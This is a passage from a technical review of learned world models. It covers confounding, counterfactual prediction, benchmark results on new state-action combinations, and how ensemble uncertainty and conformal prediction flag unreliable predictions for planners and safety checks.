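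The errors also affected planning. For each of 180 goals, a planner used each model to choose among 210 action sequences, each of which repeated one action for six steps. Every goal was the true endpoint of one of these sequences, so a planner with a perfect model would have reached them all exactly. When the training actions varied little, the chosen sequences often ended far from where the model predicted. The average miss shrank sharply as variation increased and was nearly zero at the highest levels.

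The true dynamics were linear and the observations lost no information, so neither complicated physics nor a poor encoder can explain the failure at $\sigma = 0$.

### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

So far, the reasons for the expert's choices have all been in the data. When they aren't, plenty of variation in the actions can still leave a model with the wrong effects. Explaining why requires separating three questions:

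- **Prediction:** what will happen next if the operators behave as usual?
- **Intervention:** what would happen if someone set the control to full cooling, whatever the operators would have done?
- **Counterfactual:** the vessel overheated yesterday at half cooling. Would it have overheated at full cooling, with everything else the same?

A planner or a safety check needs the answer to the intervention question, written $P(s' \mid s, \mathrm{do}(a))$. An accident investigator wants the counterfactual.

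Suppose that a reaction sometimes heats the vessel. Operators can hear it, but no gauge records it. When they hear it, they usually choose full cooling, and otherwise they usually choose half. In 1,000 records that all start at normal temperature, the vessel turns hot this often:

| Setting | Reaction | No reaction | All records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half cooling | 40 of 50 (80%) | 45 of 450 (10%) | 85 of 500 (17%) |
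| Full cooling | 180 of 450 (40%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 180 of 500 (36%) |

Full cooling halves the risk during a reaction and removes it otherwise, but a model trained on the gauge readings learns the last column, where full cooling seems to double the risk. If someone set the control without listening, the vessel would turn hot 45% of the time with half cooling and 20% with full. The model correctly predicts what happens when operators choose each setting, but it is wrong about the effects of the settings themselves.

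This is *hidden confounding*, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome. Better coverage doesn't remove it, since each setting already has 500 records. Yu's proof uses a simpler case in which the action always copies a hidden variable, and the outcome copies either the action or the hidden variable. The records look the same either way, but forcing the action changes the outcome only if the outcome copies the action.

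Yu lists the standard conditions under which records reveal the effects of interventions. First, the recorded outcome must be the one the action would produce if someone imposed it. Second, every action in question must have some chance of occurring in the given situation. The steady expert's data violate this condition. Third, once the model's inputs are known, the choice of action must give no further information about what each action would cause. The operators who listen for the reaction violate this one.

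An unmeasured factor does not confound the data if it has no influence on which action is chosen. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes partial observation from confounding in this way. For example, if a valve's corrosion is unmeasured and the operators choose settings using only the readings the model receives, the corrosion makes outcomes less certain, but the model can still learn the correct average effect of each setting.

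Recordings of skilled people are especially prone to confounding, because experts often respond to things the data doesn't record. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) treats the demonstrators' unrecorded intentions as the hidden factor, and uses differences between their policies to separate choices from physical effects. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in modular language-model agents.

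The plant's engineers could fix the problem by recording the sound or by choosing some settings at random. Sometimes very little experimentation is enough. Yu constructed a family of two-action environments in which no method can guarantee choosing the better action from recordings alone, but the result of one deliberate trial shows which one is better.

### What would have happened instead

Even when the exact distribution of outcomes is known for every action, it may not be possible to tell what a different action would have produced in a particular case. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) illustrates this with a random number $U$, distributed evenly between 0 and 1. Action $a$ produces the outcome $U$. Action $a'$ produces $U$ in one possible world and $1-U$ in another. Both actions' outcomes are evenly distributed over the same range in both worlds, so even unlimited randomised trials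 cannot distinguish the worlds. But if someone takes action $a$ and sees 0.9, action $a'$ would have produced 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other. The guess that minimises the larger possible error is 0.5, which is also the best guess without having seen the outcome.

A generative model produces outcomes by feeding random noise through a function. The paper proves that inferring the noise behind an observed outcome and reusing it with another action doesn't, in general, reveal what that action would have led to. Replacing the noise $u$ with $1-u$ for action $a'$ alone leaves every predicted distribution unchanged but reverses the counterfactual. Training can't favour either version, because no record contains the results of two actions under the same disturbance.

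Yang and colleagues point out that the data determine the average effect of switching actions, but not how often a switch does harm. This gap matters for safety. Suppose two control settings each lead to failure in 10% of cases. Switching never changes the outcome if they fail in the same cases, but if they fail in entirely different cases, it causes a failure in 10% of cases and prevents one in another 10%.

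### Reusing the surprise

Many physical systems have structure that narrows the possibilities. The correction proposed in *Counterfactual World Models* takes the observed outcome and adds the predicted difference between the two actions:

$$\hat z'(a') = z' + \mu(z,a') - \mu(z,a)$$

Here $\mu(z,a)$ is the model's average prediction. Suppose the heated vessel starts at $z = 1$, the expert chooses $a = -0.8$, and the temperature ends at 0.7 instead of the predicted 0.5. Something unrecorded added 0.2. The true rule predicts 1.4 for $a = 1$, and adding the same 0.2 gives a corrected answer of 1.6. The rule that ignores the action would give 0.7, so the accuracy of the corrected answer depends on how well the model estimates the effect of changing the action.

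The correction is exact if the disturbance adds the same amount whatever the action. Over a short time $h$, this is nearly true whenever the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. Consider a boat in a current that the model can't see. The boat's engine and the current each move it a distance proportional to $h$. A different heading changes the effect of the current only by taking the boat to a place where the current is slightly different. Formally, if $\varepsilon$ is the disturbance,

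$$z' = z + h\,v(z,a) + h\,w(z,\varepsilon) + \text{a remainder of size at most } Ch^2$$

Subtracting one action's outcome from the other's cancels the term $h\,w(z,\varepsilon)$. The disturbance then affects only the two remainders, so the typical (root-mean-square) error of the correction is at most $2Ch^2$. The disturbance moves the outcome by an amount proportional to $h$. The share of its variance that the correction fails to explain is therefore of order $h^2$, and halving the time step cuts that share to about a quarter. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions, no method using the same kind of data can improve on this rate in every such system.

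The experiments used images from physical simulators with hidden disturbances, such as an offset in a motor's target position. In four of the simulators (a robot hand, a ball and cup, a robot arm and a container of liquid), the correction raised the share of variance that the same trained models explained in the true counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%. Predictions made with the true simulator but without the observed outcome explained only about 50%. Shuffling the observed outcomes between events cut the share explained by the corrected predictions to 6% or less, which confirms that the gain came from information about the particular event.

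The best scores required a separate network, trained on labelled images, to convert the model's features into physical quantities such as joint angles. Applying the correction directly to the features explained 73–94%. Reaching 90–94% on a simulated underwater vehicle took sixteen times as much data.

The correction also helped a planner find the action that would have reached a goal in the event it had just observed. With the correction, the planner succeeded in 35–69% of cases, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but did not use the observed outcome. The benefit for later decisions depends on whether the disturbance lasts. When each step had a new, independent disturbance, the correction changed the success rate over three steps by between −4 and +6 percentage points.

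The method fails when outcomes depend on contact. A disturbance that makes a robot's pusher just miss a block completely changes the block's motion under one action and has no effect under another. On the velocities of the Push-T block, the correction explained between 6% and −44% of the variance, where a negative score is worse than always guessing the average. Predictions that ignored the observed outcome explained 20–39%. These figures use exact average predictions from the simulator, so a better world model would not have helped.

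The method also fails when the disturbance scales the command instead of adding to it, as when a worn motor delivers only part of the force requested. On the robot hand, such a fault left the correction applied to the features explaining 6–11% of the variance, compared with 41–42% without it. Records can provide some evidence of this problem, because outcomes vary more after large commands than after small ones, but they can't establish that the correction is safe to use. In the world where the other action produces $1-U$, outcomes vary equally under both actions, yet the correction returns $U$ and has four times the mean squared error of ignoring the outcome. Ruling out such cases requires knowing how the disturbance enters the system, a simulator, or trials of two actions under the same disturbance.

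## How current world models perform on new combinations

A network trained on ordinary recordings may fail to predict the effects of new combinations of states and actions, even when the structure of the environment makes those effects predictable. AnyGoal, a benchmark by Nam and colleagues, measures how well current models predict them. It adds eight variants to four simulated tasks that researchers already use to train world models. Each variant keeps the physics of its base task and the usual ranges of states and actions, but has a different goal, which leads the agent to combine them in new ways.

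| Base task | Variant with free motion | Variants with contact |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom: go through a gap in a wall to a target | TR-Route: follow a triangular path | None |
| Push-T: push a T-shaped block into a target position | Avoid-T: go to a corner without touching the block | Stack-T: turn the block round and lay it over the target to form a plus sign. Antigoal: push the block away from the target |
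| Insert-Peg: put a peg into a slot with a robot arm | Avoid-Peg: move the arm around the target without touching the peg | Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and carry it elsewhere |
| Cube: pick up a cube and put it down elsewhere | Cube-Hop: move and turn the gripper, leaving the cube alone | Cube-Diagonal: grip the cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces |

Every factor, such as the block's position or the angle of one joint, passed the separate support checks described earlier, though some passed narrowly. In TR-Route, for example, 95.7% of the actions were outside regions with very little training data, just above the 95% pass mark.

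A mechanism can still receive unfamiliar inputs when these checks pass. In Cube-Diagonal, the positions and angles of the gripper and the cube are each ordinary, but gripping the cube by its edges is a new kind of contact.

Five of the tested models work from images. LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and the Sensorimotor World Model predict features, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate images. The Sensorimotor model also learns to infer the action that links two successive sets of features. Three smaller predictors receive the true state, such as the positions of the agent and the block, so their errors can't come from misreading an image.

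All the models learned only from recordings of the base tasks. Nam and colleagues measured the error of the models' rollouts on the base tasks and the variants. They also had a planner use each model to try to get from one state in a recorded episode to the state 25 steps later. The planner used the cross-entropy method, carried out all 25 actions and could replan once.

### Free motion and contact

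The next table gives the mean squared error five steps ahead for a transformer, one of the predictors with access to the true state.

| Base task and its error | Variant | Variant's error relative to base | Planning success on base | Planning success on variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 0.000005 | TR-Route (free) | 0.05 times | 100% | 100% |
| Push-T, 0.000005 | Avoid-T (free) | 1.2 times | 93% | 100% |
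| | Stack-T (contact) | 476 times | 93% | 71% |
| | Antigoal (contact) | 52 times | 93% | 81% |
| Insert-Peg, 0.0035 | Avoid-Peg (free) | 1.5 times | 74% | 92% |
| | Extract-Peg (contact) | 54 times | 74% | 17% |
| Cube, 0.000056 | Cube-Hop (free) | 14 times | 30% | 95% |
| | Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 940 times | 30% | 19% |

In free motion, planning worked at least as well as on the base task, and the error usually stayed about the same or fell. With contact, the error rose by one to three orders of magnitude and planning got worse. A second transformer, which takes in the action differently, showed the same pattern, with errors 13 to 1,026 times as large in the contact variants.

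Some of the increase could come from the variants containing more contact, which is hard to predict in any task. But this can't explain most of it. If a fifth of the steps in the Push-T recordings involve contact, and contact is no harder to predict in the variant than in the recordings, then even a variant consisting entirely of contact would have at most five times the base error.

Cube-Hop is an exception to the split. The transformer's error rose 14-fold without any contact but stayed below 0.001, and planning success tripled. Moving only the gripper is probably an easier goal than moving the cube as well. Nam and colleagues used the variants only for testing, so we can't tell how hard Cube-Hop is for a model trained on its combinations.

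The ratios can also make a poor model look good. The third true-state predictor, a small generative model, had an error of 0.052 on the base task, more than 900 times the transformer's and about the same as the transformer's error on Cube-Diagonal. Its ratio still suggests excellent generalisation, because its error was lower on Cube-Diagonal than on the base task.

### Models that work from images

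The planning success rates for the image-based models, in per cent, were:

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| TR-Route (free) | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 |
| Push-T | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 |
| Avoid-T (free) | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Stack-T (contact) | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 |
| Antigoal (contact) | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 |
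| Insert-Peg | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 |
| Avoid-Peg (free) | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 |
| Cube | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 |
| Cube-Hop (free) | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 |
| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 |

IRASim did so badly on three of the base tasks that its results there are of little use for judging generalisation. For the other four models, planning success was lower on the contact variant than on the base task in 15 of 16 comparisons.

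These models can also fail in free motion. On Avoid-T, where the transformer with the true state reached every goal, DINO-WM's success rate fell from 74% to 11% and DriftWorld's from 43% to zero. One reason may be that familiar positions can combine into an unfamiliar image. An encoder that correctly encodes the positions of the agent and the block in training images may encode them incorrectly in a new arrangement, so the predictor starts from the wrong state.

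The Sensorimotor model maintained its performance on all four free-motion variants, but not when contact was involved. Its success in free motion may be because it has to keep the information needed to identify the action, though it also uses a shorter history than the other models.

On TR-Route, only the agent moves, and its positions are familiar, so the images are too, and misreading them can't explain the results. Over 25 steps, all five models predicted TR-Route better than the base task, and DriftWorld's error fell to about 1% of its base value. Yet planning success fell for three of the five models, including DriftWorld. On Avoid-T, DriftWorld's five-step error also fell, by 29%, but its planning success dropped to zero. On Cube-Hop, the Sensorimotor model's error rose 84-fold, but its planning success hardly changed.

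This may be partly because the error is averaged over recorded action sequences, while a planner compares thousands of unrecorded ones. The planner also needs a sensible measure of distance to the goal. Nam and colleagues suggest that a learned representation can distort the differences between states that matter for planning. Pixel differences can also be a poor measure. Two images of a small dot differ by the same amount whether the dots are two widths apart or ten, so a planner can't use that difference to judge whether it is getting closer.

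### Does the prediction depend on the action?

Nam and colleagues also tested whether LeWorldModel responds to the action it receives or mostly predicts what the expert usually does. They kept a recorded state $s$ fixed, replaced the recorded action $a$ with each of nine alternatives from a set $\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{cf}}$, and measured how much the model's internal representation $\phi$ changed:

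$$S(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{cf}}|} \sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{cf}}} \|\phi(s,a) - \phi(s,a')\|_2$$

All the alternatives were within the range of the training actions. In TwoRoom and Push-T, they formed a three-by-three grid of movements. The Insert-Peg arm has five motors, so the researchers chose nine commands that move its hand to the points of a three-by-three grid.

In all four environments, the model was less sensitive to the action in regions where the expert's behaviour was more predictable. In Push-T, for example, sensitivity was low in regions far from the block, where the expert nearly always moves towards it.

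This fits the idea that the model relies on the expert's habits, but low sensitivity isn't necessarily an error. Even a perfect model of Push-T would be less sensitive to actions when the agent is far from the block, because an action there moves only the agent, while the same action next to the block can move both. The test by Gaggar and colleagues, described earlier, avoids this problem because it compares the predicted effect of changing an action with the true effect.

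### Adding the actions nobody took

If the failures come from missing combinations, adding those combinations to the training data should help. *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) tested this on Push-T with a small model that receives both an image and the true state. The original data had 206 demonstrations and about 25,000 transitions. Pandya restarted the simulator from every fourth recorded state and ran eight demonstrated actions with random noise added, which produced about 48,000 more transitions. In each of 15 training runs, the models with and without these transitions started from the same parameters and received the same number of updates.

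The two models were equally accurate on recorded actions from held-out demonstrations, with errors of 0.012 and 0.011, so testing only on demonstrations would have shown no benefit from the extra transitions. On random actions, the model trained only on demonstrations predicted the block's movement slightly worse than a forecast that assumes the agent does nothing. Adding the extra transitions cut the model's squared error to about a third and its typical error over ten steps from 14.8 to 7.1 pixels.

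Pandya also tested how well each model ranked 256 possible plans in 1,911 states. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings rose from 0.49 to 0.80. When a planner used the model to improve on an imitation policy's proposals, the block's peak coverage of the target rose from 43.8% to 78.4%.

A policy that imitated the demonstrations covered 78.3%. The planner did complete the task more often, in 33% of episodes compared with 23%, but this advantage disappeared against a better-tuned imitation policy. Even with the extra data, the model predicted that the planner's chosen plans would bring the block 10.9 pixels closer to the target, and on average they brought it 1.2 pixels closer. Scoring the same proposals with the simulator instead of the model raised coverage by 12.2 points, so errors in the model were still substantially reducing the planner's coverage.

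The added transitions changed both the states and the actions that the data covered, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of varying the action. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any state. Pandya restarted it about 6,000 times. A robotics team can't reset a real block to exactly the same position and velocity that often, and a plant operator may not be able to restore an earlier state at all.

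### Equal on familiar tasks, far apart on new ones

Architecture can matter as much as data, and ordinary tests can miss this too. A *world action model* is a robot policy that learns to predict future video along with its own next actions. Generating video is slow, so some designs do it only in training and skip it when the robot acts. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, compared the two approaches using the same underlying network, data and training budget. The part that chooses actions could use the network's representation of the future in only one version. The table gives their success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

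| Test | With the future | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Changes such as new camera angles, lighting and layouts | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| Unseen tasks | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| Unseen tasks, after training on videos of them that don't include the actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

The last row comes closest to a test of recombination. The network's training data included videos of the new tasks and examples of actions for other tasks, but no examples of actions for the new ones. The two designs differ by 64 points on the new tasks, compared with less than one point on familiar tasks.

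Zhou and colleagues found that the first design doesn't need to predict the future accurately to succeed. The video part of the network normally starts from random noise and refines it into frames over ten passes. On one group of tasks, stopping after a single pass, with the future frames still pure noise, kept almost all the benefit. The other nine passes added less than two points in any of the tests. A version trained to work this way reached 79.5% on the changed scenes and ran almost four times as fast as the full design.

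These are success rates for policies, not prediction errors. A policy can use what a network has learned about motion even if the network never correctly predicts what happens in the new situation, whereas a planner or a safety check needs that prediction.

### Can a model stand in for real trials?

Testing a robot policy takes hundreds of supervised trials, and some of the most important ones are too dangerous to run. A world model could replace some of these trials by generating what the robot's cameras would show after each action the policy chooses. The policy then responds to the generated images. If the policy is new or the scene has changed, the model has to predict the results of combinations of states and actions that its training data may not contain.

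Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this idea in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They adapted the company's video generator, Veo 2, to take a robot's planned movements as input and produce matching views from four cameras. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. Each simulated trial lasted eight seconds, and people judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded.

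In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. To test new scenes, the researchers altered the first frame with an image editor and then built the same scene in reality. They changed the background, added a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or gave the robot an unfamiliar object to handle. For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. Predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.86, though this estimate is rough because there were only a handful of conditions. The policies were hardest to compare on unfamiliar objects because they all usually failed.

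The team also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard when told to close the laptop. Both happened again when the team set up the scenes with real props. This use of a world model is promising because a correct warning is valuable even if many other predictions are wrong. But Choromanski and colleagues give only examples and don't report what share of dangerous behaviours the simulator caught, so a scene with no warning can't be assumed safe. They also found that the simulator made errors when simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

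A high correlation between success rates can also hide mistakes about *why* a policy fails. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, looked for such mistakes in seven video world models. Their main test ran each of five policies 50 times on each of 20 tasks in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of a two-armed robot. They classified each failure as a planning error, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the right one, and recorded the stage at which it occurred. To find out how much of any disagreement was due to chance, they ran RoboTwin a second time from the same starting scenes.

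| Correlation across the five policies | Simulator run twice | Best world model | Worst world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.942 | 0.597 | −0.307 |
| Frequency of each type of failure | 0.814 | 0.402 | −0.102 |
| Frequency of failure at each stage | 0.903 | 0.095 | −0.123 |

Even the model that compared success rates best could barely compare the stages at which policies fail, with a correlation of 0.052. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of trials and while placing a block in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%, which would have led an engineer relying on it to try to improve placing instead of grasping.

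Zhang and colleagues then looked for small changes to a scene that make a policy much less reliable. They selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, and measured the rates again with fresh trials. The world models underestimated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to zero. Two models predicted a fall of 20 points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement.

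Selecting large differences makes some understatement likely, since even a model with no information about the change would usually understate it. But the models also often got the direction of the change wrong. The best model for each kind of change got it right 69% of the time for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size, compared with at least 95% for repeated simulator runs.

The Google DeepMind results look much better, but the two studies used different models, robots and measures. Choromanski and colleagues compared success rates pooled over many scenes, so errors on individual tasks could cancel out. Zhang and colleagues calculated correlations within each task and then averaged them. A world model may therefore be good enough to choose between two versions of a policy and still predict unreliably whether the chosen one will work with a bottle at a particular angle.

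These errors probably arise partly because recordings contain too few failures. All seven models had their final training on expert demonstrations. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that video models such as Cosmos-Predict 2 often show a successful grasp when the gripper narrowly missed. They trained a model on both successful and nearly successful attempts to predict the video and whether the task succeeded. The main training set had 35,000 recordings from 23 simulated tasks. Adapting the model to a new task required about 50 successes and 50 failures.

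Near misses are useful data because they lie close to the boundary between success and failure, where a small change in the action has a large effect. When Liu and colleagues tested their model on eight tasks, the outcome in the generated video matched the true outcome in 78% to 94% of cases. However, they had recorded failures on each of these tasks, so they didn't test how the model would do on a task for which its training data included only successes.

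### Designing a convincing test

To test whether a model can handle new combinations, an experiment should vary whether a combination occurs in the training data and keep everything else the same. An engineer could do this in the small plant with one of the recorded combinations, such as a normal temperature with the cooling off. The engineer would train one model on data without that combination and another on the same number of records with it included, then compare how well they predict its outcome. The outcome is equally hard to predict for both models, so a consistent gap between their errors over several training runs must come from the missing data. Comparing a new task with an old one, as AnyGoal does, can't rule out that the new task is harder or easier.

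In a plant with many gauges, the engineer should do this separately for combinations that are new only as a whole and for those that give at least one mechanism unfamiliar inputs. An average over both would depend mostly on how many of each the test contains.

The choice of actions matters as much as the choice of states. The test should include actions that a planner would consider, and it should try different actions from the same state so that the engineer can compare the predicted differences with the real ones. A model should at least beat a forecast that ignores the action, and repeated runs of the real system show how accurate any prediction could be. If the test measures planning success, the planner, the goals and how often it replans should also stay the same.

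Four environments are too few to support general conclusions about world models. Hansen and Wang's 210 tasks, covered in the next section, offer far more variety. But even in a large test, an engineer can withhold a combination and check the model's prediction only if someone has recorded the outcome, so they can't use the operators' records to test any prediction about a hot vessel with the cooling off.

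## Detecting and filling the gaps in a model's knowledge

A world model can be useful even if it is wrong about some state-action pairs, as long as its users know which predictions not to trust. If the small plant's model flagged its prediction for a hot vessel with the cooling off as unreliable, the operators could leave the cooling on. The warnings have to be selective, because flagging every pair would avoid misleading the operators but would not help them choose an action.

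An outcome can be uncertain because it is random or because the model lacks data about it. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*, and only epistemic uncertainty indicates a gap in the data. For example, a vessel in a well-recorded state may have an even chance of warming or cooling. If the model already has the odds right, more data won't make the outcome more certain. What happens to a hot vessel with the cooling off may be perfectly predictable, but the model can't predict it reliably because nobody has recorded it.

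### Disagreement within an ensemble

A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an *ensemble*, a group of networks (often five) that learn from the same data but start from different random parameters. Where data are plentiful, training pushes all the networks towards the same prediction. Where there are none, their predictions are free to differ. One measure of uncertainty is the largest distance between any two predictions:

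$$u(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \|f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\|$$

In the heated vessel example, the expert always chooses $a = -0.8z$. One network might learn the true rule while another learns $z' = 1.3z + a$, which fits the expert's records equally well. At $z = 1$, both networks predict the same result for the expert's action, but their predictions for heating at $a = 1$ differ by 0.9. This difference is a useful warning that the data don't determine the effect of heating.

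### Keeping a planner near known pairs

A planner tends to pick plans whose value the model overestimates, and an uncertainty estimate can counter this by making doubtful pairs less attractive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the general form of the penalty:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the planner penalises uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 10 for leaving a hot vessel uncooled, with an uncertainty of 4, and a reward of 7 for full cooling, with an uncertainty of 0.1. Without a penalty, the planner leaves the vessel uncooled. With $\lambda = 2$, the scores become 2 and 6.8, so the planner chooses full cooling.

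Two methods established this approach for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward, based on the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state. In its experiments on standard tasks, penalties based on predicted standard deviations did about as well as penalties based on the networks' disagreement. They did better on tasks that took the agent outside the data, and both kinds did much better than no penalty. *MOReL* (2020) instead divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. In the practical version that *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes, a pair is unknown if the networks' disagreement exceeds a threshold. If the agent reaches an unknown pair in the model, it goes to an artificial halt state and receives a large negative reward.

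The simulation lemma shows how large a penalty has to be to rule out overestimates. An L1 error of $e$ at one pair changes the predicted value by at most $\gamma e/(2(1-\gamma))$. If $u$ is never smaller than the L1 error, the rewards are correct and $\lambda = \gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$, no policy has a higher value in the penalised model than in the real environment. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda$ is 49.5, so misplacing 1% of the probability brings a penalty about as large as the largest reward available in a step.

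However, an ensemble's disagreement may be smaller than its error. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the uncertainty estimate must stay accurate as the learned policy moves away from the behaviour policy. It also cites work that got better results by ignoring model uncertainty and making the value estimates conservative instead.

Penalties can also make an agent too cautious. *When World Models Lie* (2026) tested UNISafe, a safety filter that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, on a robot arm working near a vase. When the world model no longer matched the environment, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the methods compared. But the predictions in its ensemble differed so often that the robot kept switching to its safety policy and stalled before finishing the task.

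### When the networks agree and are wrong

The main objection to using uncertainty estimates to detect gaps in a model's knowledge is that the estimates are also learned functions of the state and action, so they too have to generalise to untried pairs.

The heated vessel shows how it can fail. Suppose five linear models start with random parameters close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and gradient descent fits them to the steady expert's records. Gradient descent changes the parameters only in directions that affect predictions on the recorded data. Of all the rules that fit, the five models therefore end up close to the same one:

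$$z' = 0.305z - 0.244a$$

According to this rule, heating cools the vessel. For $z = 1$ and $a = 1$, the five models predict about 0.06, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. The true value is 1.4, so the error is nearly a hundred times the standard deviation. The models would disagree more if they started from larger random parameters, but the size of the disagreement would then depend on the developers' choice of starting values and not on anything about the vessel.

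In practice, disagreement among a world model's networks is often informative, but not reliably so. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) examined RWM-U, a published model of a four-legged robot that uses the disagreement among five networks as a penalty. Over a hundred steps, the disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error, so it was a good guide to which predictions were worse. But the true value fell within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, rather than the expected 68% or so.

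This was partly because the released code averages the five predictions after each step and feeds the average back to every network, so differences never build up. Feeding each network its own predictions instead raised the figure to 33%. The networks also share most of their layers, so their predictions can differ only over information that those layers pass on. Although Singh's data cover one robot and one way of walking, they show why a good ranking may be enough to choose the safer of two plans but not to decide whether either is safe enough.

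The ranking can also be unreliable for unusual actions. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five image-based models of a simulated running robot. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the prediction error for actions from a trained policy, but only 0.03 for random actions, which is indistinguishable from zero. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking for those five models, but the same formula made it slightly worse for two other types of model. In those two types, disagreement alone had correlations of 0.78 and 0.42 with the error, so its reliability varies a lot between models.

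The estimated uncertainty can even fall after a rollout goes wrong. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) used four simulated control tasks to study the type of model found in earlier versions of Dreamer. Rollouts that started in unfamiliar states tended to drift towards familiar ones, even when the real system did something else. Disagreement then fell while the error stayed high. Suppose every network in the small plant example wrongly predicts that an uncooled hot vessel returns to normal. From the next step on, the rollout contains only well-recorded pairs, so the networks' predictions agree. In the study, the model also overestimated rewards when the familiar states had high rewards.

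Even a perfect estimate of prediction error might not identify bad plans. In tests of LeWorldModel on Push-T, *stable-worldmodel* (2026) found that the prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

### What a 95% guarantee leaves out

*Conformal prediction* provides a guarantee that holds however bad the model is. An engineer sets aside $n$ recorded transitions that the model did not train on and measures its error on each. To allow a share $\alpha$ of misses, the engineer takes $q$ to be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest error. The prediction for a new pair is then a set:

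$$C(s,a) = \{\, s' : \|s' - f(s,a)\| \le q \,\}$$

With 999 transitions and $\alpha = 0.05$, $q$ is the 950th smallest error. If the new transition comes from the same distribution as the others, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. The set therefore contains the true next state with at least 95% probability. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies the method to learned dynamics and notes that it needs adapting for predictions over time. The simplest adaptation divides the permitted 5% chance of a miss equally among the steps, so a 95% guarantee for an entire 100-step rollout requires a 99.95% guarantee at each step.

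The guarantee is an average over queries, and it can hold while the sets miss every case of one kind. Suppose 4% of the queries to a plant's model concern emergencies:

| Queries | Number | True next state in the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | 9,600 | 9,504 | 99% |
| Emergencies | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,504 | 95.04% |

Raising the coverage target doesn't necessarily help. The shortcut model of the small plant, which predicts that a hot vessel always returns to normal, is wrong on only 3 of 2,000 records. Even with a 99.8% guarantee calibrated on those records, the prediction sets could contain only the predicted temperature, and they would be wrong every time a hot vessel got half cooling.

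A separate guarantee for each pair would be better, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that this is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), any method that achieved it with continuous inputs would have to return trivial sets. An engineer can calibrate separately for a few groups of pairs, but a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 records in each group. The group of hot vessels with half cooling has only three records, so its prediction set would have to include every temperature.

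The guarantee also depends on the policy that produced the calibration data. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested this with a published version of DINO-WM and 192 recorded transitions from a real robot arm. They calibrated on a sample weighted towards small movements and tested on one weighted towards large movements. Sets meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered only 55%, although neither the model nor the robot had changed.

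Mittal and Gupta restored coverage to 91% by weighting each calibration error by how many times more often its state-action pair occurs under the new policy than in the calibration data. The maximum of this ratio is the concentrability coefficient. Coverage was the same whether they used the exact weights or estimated them with a classifier trained to distinguish calibration pairs from those produced by the new policy. The classifier needs examples of the new pairs but not their outcomes. Because a few weights were very large, the 500 calibration transitions were only as informative as about 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at five made better use of the sample but cut coverage to 84%.

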